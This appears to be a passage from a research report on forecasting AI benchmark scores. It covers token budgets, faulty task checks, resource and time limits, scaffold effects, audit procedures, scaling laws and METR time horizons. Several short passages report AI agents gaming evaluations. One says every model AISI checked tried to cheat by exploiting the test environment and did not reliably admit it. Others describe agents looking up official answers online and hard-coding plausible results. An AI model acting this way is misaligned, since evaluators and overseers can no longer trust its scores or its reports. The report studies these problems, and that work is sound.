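AISI normally limits its hacking runs to 2.5 million tokens. This keeps results comparable over time and the test sufficiently hard, since the newest models solve nearly everything without the limit. To measure how much the limit lowers performance, AISI estimated the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that each model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, increasing the budget to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

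The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Task length would have roughly tripled at the large budget in the time it seemed to double at the small one. A forecaster who extended the small-budget trend would therefore underestimate both the current task length and how fast it is growing.

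The exact size of this effect is doubtful. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours long and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour estimate is probably beyond what the tasks can measure. The direction is more credible, because older models also gained less than newer ones from the extra tokens in the March study.

AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. In July it described the work behind this figure as forthcoming. Chance could explain many of these lower scores. If two models each have a 90% chance of solving a task on any run, and each gets five runs, the newer one will score lower 27% of the time. Without a baseline for chance, such as the shuffled groups that Zhong and colleagues used for BERT, the figure doesn't show how many tasks newer models are truly worse at. Still,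 the figure is a reason not to assume that a newer model will repeat every success of the old one.

### Flat curves and what stops a run

A larger token budget may fail to raise scores because of the test's rules. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, this rule ended about 99% of the failed runs, and only 1% ran out of tokens. Most of the failed agents had stopped long before reaching the token limit, so raising it could hardly have helped them. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 39% of failed runs used the whole budget, which is consistent with scores there still rising.

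Longer runs barely changed HealthBench results, but splitting the largest budget into ten separate runs raised the share of tasks with at least one passing answer from 50% to 78%. Part of that gain may be false, because a language model graded the answers, its scores were noisy, and the best of ten scores is more likely to include an error in the agent's favour. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that is only true when scores are averaged.

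A curve can also level off because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little left to solve. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, levelled off at a low score, and Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven earlier models on The Last Ones and a second simulated attack, observed no plateau.

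Even when the flattening is real, forecasters can't determine its cause from the curve alone. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the curve whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Better training in security might fix the first problem, while the second might need a different model or scaffold. Forecasters do know that the step was possible, because Opus 4.6 got further in the same network.

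The range of budgets tested also affects the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from an international testing exercise, reports that a much larger budget brought one model almost no benefit on the Cybench hacking tasks. But the exercise limited runs to 2.5 or 5 million tokens and simulated smaller budgets by counting only the successes that fit within them. Its curve therefore could not show gains like AISI's late successes, which began at 10 million tokens.

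Inferring small-budget scores from long runs can also understate what an agent would achieve if it planned for a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues set the largest budget as the limit for every run and worked out the scores at smaller budgets from when each success came. METR points out that separate runs at each budget could give different results, because an agent that knows its budget is small may choose a quicker approach.

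### Feedback and differences between releases

More tokens help most when an agent can find out whether its work is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting agents answer repeatedly raised their success rate by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

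Feedback is realistic for many attacks, since an intruder can see whether a password works, but less realistic for expert questions, where nobody tells the person asking which of ten answers is correct. Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because an agent got credit for a correct answer that it later replaced with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A forecast about real use should use the scoring rule that matches what the user could check.

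Successive releases differ in more than size. Some of FrontierMath's public problems may also have been in the training data of newer models, which would exaggerate the large gains on that benchmark. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of AISI's simulated networks. The results are therefore more useful for forecasting how the next release will perform than for predicting the effect of extra parameters alone.

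The studies are also not independent. The McFadyen and Jorgensen studies and AISI's own posts share researchers, and McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's hacking runs. The studies' agreement on hacking is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams using separate tasks would be.

Some late successes may not be real solutions. AISI has begun checking whether models cheat in its hacking tests, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of completing the task. Every model it checked tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Someone therefore has to inspect how an agent achieved a late success before counting the task as one the model can do.

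## Audits of what limits a task's outcome

Failures need as much inspection as late successes. An auditor can seldom tell from scores alone whether an instance is capped or out of reach. The run log, which records what the agent read, typed and saw, is often more useful. For example, if the agent repairs a program correctly and the check rejects the repair, the check is capping the result. A better model might succeed if the log instead shows the agent repeating the same useless move until its time runs out.

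*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites or desktop software. The agent had failed in 122 of the runs. In 16 it had done the task but the check wrongly rejected the result, in seven the task was broken, and five were unclear. Counting the wrong rejections and the broken tasks, about 15% of the recorded failures were wrong.

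In the largest group of genuine failures (36 of 122), the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A model that noticed this could try something else, so such failures suggest that an instance is out of reach rather than capped.

### Faulty checks and missing information

Faults are much more common among tasks that a strong model keeps failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

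In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description never mentioned. One task is to change pylint, a program that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

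In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One such task was based on a change to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three bugs, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a forecaster who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models themselves were reaching a limit. The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

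Information can also be missing from the environment. Dong and colleagues describe a task in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, that depended on the computer's battery percentage. The folder that should have held this figure was empty on the virtual machine, so no agent could succeed. In AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine, then a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) from another.

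Changes made after a benchmark's release can limit the score an agent can reach. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered one leading agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points. A newer model tested after such changes may therefore look weaker than it is.

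Repairing a task and rerunning the same agents gives more direct evidence of a cap. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, although reviewers had checked every task before release. On five of the repaired tasks, success rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the new checks accepted valid solutions the old ones had rejected.

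The repairs didn't help every agent. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over seven points more than the general trend, while the two weakest of the 19 agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents still failed them after the faults were fixed. The faults had made the difference between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was.

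### Machine and time limits

An agent can have the skill for a task and still fail because its computer has too little memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model, run with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six machine configurations. The strictest gave each task exactly its recommended resources and shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded them. The loosest set no limit. The table shows three of the six.

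| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Allowing three times the recommended amount prevented most of the errors but had no clear effect on success, because most of the runs that crashed had not been on track to solve the task. A crash therefore doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

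Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost four points, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of this gain. Anthropic attributes the extra successes to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software packages.

A memory limit can cap one model's result on a task instance but not another's. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models first install a large set of data-analysis packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the code for the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Evaluators can't assume that a stronger model will choose the approach that needs less memory.

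How much extra memory raises scores depends on the tasks. Anthropic's scores rose by only 1.54 points with five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times.

Time limits can matter more. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues examined had run out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline scaffold, mostly because Terminus-2 was slower. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed that gap and cut the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to five.

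Under the longer limits, few runs still ran out of time, except those of some small models, but every model that Buchanan and colleagues tracked left some tasks unsolved. A forecaster can largely rule out time as the cause of those failures. As with token budgets, the evaluator has to raise the time limit to learn whether it was causing failures.

### Scaffolds and shared ceilings

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second has the same model take turns as planner, actor and rater. The third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The table shows success rates on the 86 harder questions.

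| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Replacing ReAct with the planner, actor and rater raised Opus's score by 28 points. With ReAct, Opus scored only about four points higher than Sonnet, so a forecaster might have concluded that a still stronger Claude model would gain little. With the planner, actor and rater, Sonnet also scored far higher, and Opus led by nine points. Both leads are imprecise because there were so few questions, but the models clearly did not cause the apparent ceiling in the fifties.

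The 28 points may overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure. The figures leave out attempts hit by a software fault that affected only the Claude models, mostly in the second and third scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the spread for Opus is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had the same tools and gave Opus almost the same score, so much of Opus's gain could come from the tools. For Haiku, those two scaffolds differed by 26 points, which the tools can't explain.

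Opus 4.5 improved even more on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, because the scaffold and the grading had both lowered its score. The leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold and 33% with a general-purpose one. With Claude Code, the same model scored 78%, according to the page *Claude Code*. Claude Code's advantage was especially large after the maintainers corrected a few grading errors by hand, according to the note on *CORE-Bench Hard*. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the three days of checking after which they declared the benchmark solved.

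If every model stops at the same score in one scaffold, the evaluator should try another scaffold before concluding that larger models won't help. A forecast for a fixed scaffold may still be correct, because an instance can be task-limited in that scaffold, but the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who builds a better scaffold.

### False successes

Two models can also appear to solve the same instance when neither did the intended work. Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. By design, 38% of its airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. On these tasks, an agent passes if the booking database stays the same. An agent that returns an empty response therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o passed. These instances would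 look saturated for models of any size.

Weak checks can inflate scores on security tests too. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit real flaws in web applications. One kind of attack extracts information by making a database pause and timing its reply. The check for this attack only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This flaw raised measured success by about 33 points. A forecaster using the inflated score could raise a false alarm now and later miss the arrival of a model that can really carry out the attack.

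OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. The best score had already reached 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

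Some of those passes may come from tests that accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI's engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while its automated review flagged it as the main fault in 4.1%. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. A task judged to be broken may therefore still have a success rate above zero.

Leaked answers can have the same effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. A forecast that the task was capped would have been wrong about the score, even though the success was not evidence of greater programming skill. If a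 larger model has memorized more of its training data than a smaller one, leaked answers can also create discordant instances.

Agents can also find answers during a run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They used a language-model tool to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the official answers online. To pass the tests on two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs instead of calculating them.

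A scaffold can leak answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a τ-bench scaffold included test tasks among its worked examples. The problem was not clear from the scores alone, and they noticed it only after paying for the runs. They then had to discard those results.

### An audit sequence for shared failures

When all models fail an instance, an auditor can work through the possible causes in this order:

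1. Run the reference solution several times in the environment that agents receive. If it fails, the task or its environment is faulty. Buchanan and colleagues found that this caught every task broken by outside changes, whereas cheaper language models often disagreed about which tasks had this fault.

2. Check whether the agent has enough information. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether a competent developer who reads only the instructions could reasonably discover the expected approach. This matters even if the reference solution passes, because its writer may have known something that the agent cannot find out, such as the code for a locked machine.

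3. Read the logs of several models to see where each run failed. Screenshots help with visual tasks. Without them, the two language models that Dong and colleagues used as judges found eight and six wrongly rejected successes, compared with 14 and 10 when they had the screenshots.

4. Relax one limit at a time, such as memory, working time, token budget or the choice of scaffold. Changing several together would not show which one mattered. If no single change helps, relax them all, since a task may need both more memory and more time. If that works, restore the limits one by one.

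5. Rerun the same models after each change, with enough runs to detect an occasional success.

An obstacle that appears in the log of a failed run may not have caused the failure. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met at least one environmental obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of failed tasks. But some of those agents would probably have failed anyway, as most of the crashed runs in Anthropic's experiment would have.

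An instance is probably out of reach rather than capped if it has a working reference solution and sufficient instructions, but agents with generous limits still choose the wrong approach. The audit doesn't show how much stronger a model has to be to solve it.

Auditors can automate much of this work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a language-model system that first looks for faults in a task's instructions, reference solution and checks without running an agent, then also uses run logs if they are available. Buchanan and colleagues' reported figures for their own system imply that it flagged 20 of the 28 tasks they eventually repaired and 15 of the other 61.

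Such an audit can be far more informative than extra failed runs. In the earlier example, twenty failures raised an evaluator's belief that an instance was capped from 80% to 84%. If the automated audit flags capped instances as often as it flagged the repaired tasks, a flag would raise this belief to 94%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to 66%. These figures are optimistic because the system helped choose which tasks to repair. A person should also review the result, since an instance without a flag is still more likely than not to be capped.

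### What a repair changes

A repaired task is a new instance with its own curve. An auditor could repair the sympy task by deleting the tests for the two bugs that the description omits, or by adding those bugs to the description. The first version requires one fix and the second requires three, so a model's success rate may differ between them. Forecasters therefore have to specify which version their forecast covers.

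Which version of the tasks to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. To predict the next model's published score, a forecaster should keep the faulty tasks, because they will still affect that score. To predict what the model could do in an attack, the forecaster needs tasks whose checks are sound and that give the model the memory and time a real attacker would have.

Scores on the original version of Terminal-Bench aren't directly comparable with scores on the repaired version. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both, the overall ranking changed little, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points. In their runs with longer time limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repairs and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. A forecaster who compared an old model's score on the original version with a new model's score on the repaired one could mistake the effect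 of the repairs for progress, so the evaluator has to run the old model again on the repaired tasks.

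## Forecasts of benchmark scores from scaling laws, checked against results

Even with sound tasks and generous limits, a forecaster has to estimate how strong the next model will be and how that strength will change its scores. The oldest approach uses scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small training runs and extend to larger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's average error in predicting text falls in a regular way as its size, data and training compute grow. Hoffmann and colleagues improved the estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use their formula to compare models:

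L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers estimate the other constants from training runs. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term. The third term would stay the same unless the developer also added data.

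Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also gives the best balance between model size and data for a given amount of compute. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than the formula's optimum, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ in prediction error.

### From prediction error to task success

Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so the formula can't be used to tell whether a slightly lower average comes from a small improvement on every subject or a large one on computer security alone. The formula also covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out later training, the scaffold and the token budget, which all affect whether an agent completes a task.

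Researchers have tried to forecast task scores by plotting them against model size, compute or prediction error. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes mixed results, with some scores rising suddenly, some falling as models grow, and some falling before they rise. Prediction error tracks capability much more regularly when model size and design change but the training data stay the same. This helps a developer planning a larger run on the same data, but outsiders comparing successive releases usually can't assume that the data stayed the same.

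Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes this as 39% of tasks scaling reliably, which overstates the finding, because scores that don't fit a straight line may follow a regular curve instead. Still, if an evaluator's five most dangerous tasks resemble these cases, a straight line would fit only about two of them well.

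### Sudden jumps and pass-or-fail scoring

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers score answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) discussed tasks on which small models score near zero and larger ones suddenly do well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that such jumps depend heavily on the scoring rule and can disappear under a different one.

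Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all ten must be right, and a model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others.

| Model | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6% |
| B | 70% | 3% |
| C | 80% | 11% |
| D | 90% | 35% |
| E | 95% | 60% |

Across models A to D, the share of correct tokens rises by ten percentage points per model, while the share of correct answers barely changes at first and then rises steeply. On a 20-question test, there is an even chance that A and B would both score zero.

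For safety, the pass-or-fail result is often the one that matters, since a model that gets 90% of a password right is still locked out. Partial credit, such as AISI's count of completed steps in its simulated network attack, is a useful early warning because it shows improvement before any run succeeds. But an agent that completes 31 of 32 steps may still be unable to do the last one, so partial credit doesn't show how close a model is to success.

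*Small-Scale Experiments* cites Du and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity in scores without eliminating it. A forecaster can therefore expect a finer measure to make some sudden changes predictable, but not all of them.

### Predicting scores through a general ability

A forecaster can also estimate a model's general ability from its benchmark scores instead of its prediction error. Ruan and colleagues did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by finding the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across models. This combination, the first principal component or PC-1, explained about 80% of the variation in scores, according to Pimpale and colleagues. However, the method can't forecast results for a new model family until someone has run several benchmarks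 on a model from that family.

Pimpale and colleagues start from the release date instead, which a forecaster can choose in advance. Their method has two steps. They predict ability from the date with a straight line, then convert ability into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

ability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × ability + f)))

They fit the straight line only to models that led the field when they came out, because the forecast is about the best model available. They fit the S-shaped curve to all the models. Besides PC-1, they tried measuring ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo ratings are available for nearly all leading models and have no maximum, but they only measure a model relative to the others on the site.

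In an invented example, ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit adds 1 to *e* × ability + *f*. A benchmark on which the best model now scores 50% would reach 73% in one year and 88% in two. If the ability forecast were wrong by half a unit in either direction, next year's score could be from 62% to 82%. The same error around a forecast of 95% would give a range of only 92% to 97%. Scores are therefore hardest to predict in the middle of the scale.

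Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 models by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table shows the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Ability measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two-step methods that start from the release date did best. Pimpale and colleagues speculate that the date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The evidence is limited because the data included few leading models, some of the forecasts were for only two months ahead, and none of the six benchmarks in this test involved agents.

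### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. The third, RE-Bench, consists of machine learning research tasks, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. One set of forecasts assumes a simple scaffold with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The other also uses the best results on public leaderboards, where developers have tuned their scaffolds. In the table, a "high score" means 90% on the first two benchmarks with the best scaffolds, and 1 on RE-Bench.

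| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | Expected date of a high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, less than the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the earlier test. When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62.2% with the best public scaffold, so a forecast of no further progress would have been almost 19 points too low.

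One possible reason for the error is that the S-shaped curve for this benchmark rises to 100%. OpenAI's audit later implied a ceiling of 83.6% if no model could pass a faulty task. Some models do pass such tasks, so the true ceiling is unclear. But an audit before the forecast would have given a reason to expect less than 87%.

The 54% forecast applies only to the simple scaffold, so leaderboard scores can't be used to check it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in that scaffold, some 29 points less than in the best public one. To check the forecast, an evaluator would have to run a model from January 2026 in the same scaffold.

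Progress on Cybench seems to have been faster than forecast. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has nearly saturated the benchmark. If that means a score of at least 90%, the model reached it about eight months before the expected date, at the start of the 95% interval. The January forecast of 66% was probably also too low, although an April result cannot prove this.

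Both forecasts depend on the same prediction of general ability. If that prediction had been the main problem, both forecasts should have been wrong in the same direction. The errors more likely arose in predicting each benchmark score from general ability. For example, hacking skill may have grown faster than general ability, or developers may have improved their hacking scaffolds. The forecast predicted slower progress than occurred on the benchmark more closely tied to dangerous use.

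The RE-Bench forecast is too vague to help with planning. Its 95% interval covers almost eight years, so nearly any result would be consistent with it.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August that year, according to a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The best score then was about 75%, so the forecast was about 10 percentage points too high.

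### Time horizons

METR measures a model's ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than an Elo rating. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates it. Several software engineers attempt each task, typically about four, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks where this didn't give a usable figure, METR used an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR fits this curve to each model's results:

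log(odds of success) = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*). In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average value of *b* on its software tasks is about 0.6. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. The table shows what this implies for models with three different horizons.

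| Task length for humans | Horizon 4 hours | Horizon 8 hours | Horizon 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 35% | 69% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 14% | 40% |

On this curve, doubling the horizon raises the success rate by at most 15 percentage points at any task length. A model completes some tasks much longer than its horizon. Tasks have to be about one-fifth as long for a success rate of 80% rather than 50%.

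In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, the same increase as from the first column of the table to the last. The leading public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The new doubling time is about 110 days. Earlier estimates ranged from 89 to 196 days, depending on the period and tasks METR used. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks changed. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

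Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. Extending that by a year gives about 19 hours on the trend since 2019 (doubling every 196 days), about 37 hours on the trend since 2023, and about 92 hours on the trend since 2024 (doubling every 89 days), so the choice of trend changes the forecast almost fivefold. The November 2026 result was 27 hours, between the first two forecasts. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

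Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar forecast. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. But the November result was close to her original figure. The March estimate was weak evidence for a large revision because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

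Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a consistent error in human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. A forecast that horizons will double again is therefore safer than one that they will reach exactly 40 hours. The reanalysis couldn't test whether stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks, which might still bias the trend.

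### Task length as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon is informative only if longer tasks are harder for the models. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. The time humans took predicted difficulty well overall, but hardly at all for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also warn that the relationship might change again for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

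Task length can predict failure less well for stronger models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR found that the time humans needed seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. Critics of METR's chart have also pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. Noise could partly explain that result, because even the enlarged suite had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

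A horizon also applies only to one kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for software and reasoning tasks. Video length predicted the difficulty of video questions so poorly that METR considered a horizon unsuitable for them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. This is a strong objection to applying benchmark horizons to ordinary research work, but the in-house tasks differ too much from METR's to show that the horizons are wrong for the benchmark tasks themselves.

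*How to game the METR plot* objects that the steady doubling of the time horizon follows almost automatically from the fitted curve. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in growth over time, but the choice of task lengths does affect the shape of the trend. Suppose a suite has ten one-minute tasks, ten two-minute tasks, ten four-minute tasks and so on, and each new model also solves the ten tasks at the next length. The number of tasks solved rises by ten each time, while the horizon doubles. Exponential growth in the horizon and steady growth in the number of tasks solved would then describe the same results.

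When METR estimated time horizons from overall success rates alone, the results were usually within 25% of those from task-by-task data. A time horizon is easier to understand than an overall success rate, but it provides little more information about which tasks a model can solve.

### Progress during long runs

The curve in *EdgeBench* describes how an agent's score rises while it works on a task, so its horizontal axis is working time rather than model size. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the scores closely follow this formula:

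score = maximum / (1 + (*m*/time)^β)

Here *m* is the time at which the agent reaches half its eventual maximum score, and β controls how steeply the score rises. The curve explained about 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. This close fit is less surprising because each score is the agent's best so far and can never fall. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

When fitted to the first 6.5 hours of work, the curve also forecast average performance up to 12 hours with a typical error below one point. But the forecast extended to less than twice the working time used for the fit, and the model and tasks stayed the same. It does not predict how the maximum or the halfway time will change in a larger model, and an average maximum of 70% would not identify the tasks on which more time would not help.

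*EdgeBench* also compares successive models and estimates that the speed at which agents improve during a run has doubled about every three months since September 2025. But a stronger model that improves faster may reach the same result sooner without solving anything new.

### Using a total when only a few tasks matter

In a note on measures of agents' ability, METR tentatively suggests that an overall pass rate could be enough if every task is equally valuable or if all agents find the same tasks hardest. The first condition clearly doesn't hold for a safety evaluator who cares about three attacks out of 100 tasks. The second is only roughly true of real agents, as their discordant instances show. Owen ran into this limit with compute-based forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict aggregate performance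 on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones.

A success rate taken from a horizon also doesn't apply equally to every task of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas the simple curve predicted about 60%. A 50% success rate on four-hour tasks may therefore mean that the model nearly always solves half of them and nearly always fails the rest. Retrying a task would then help little.

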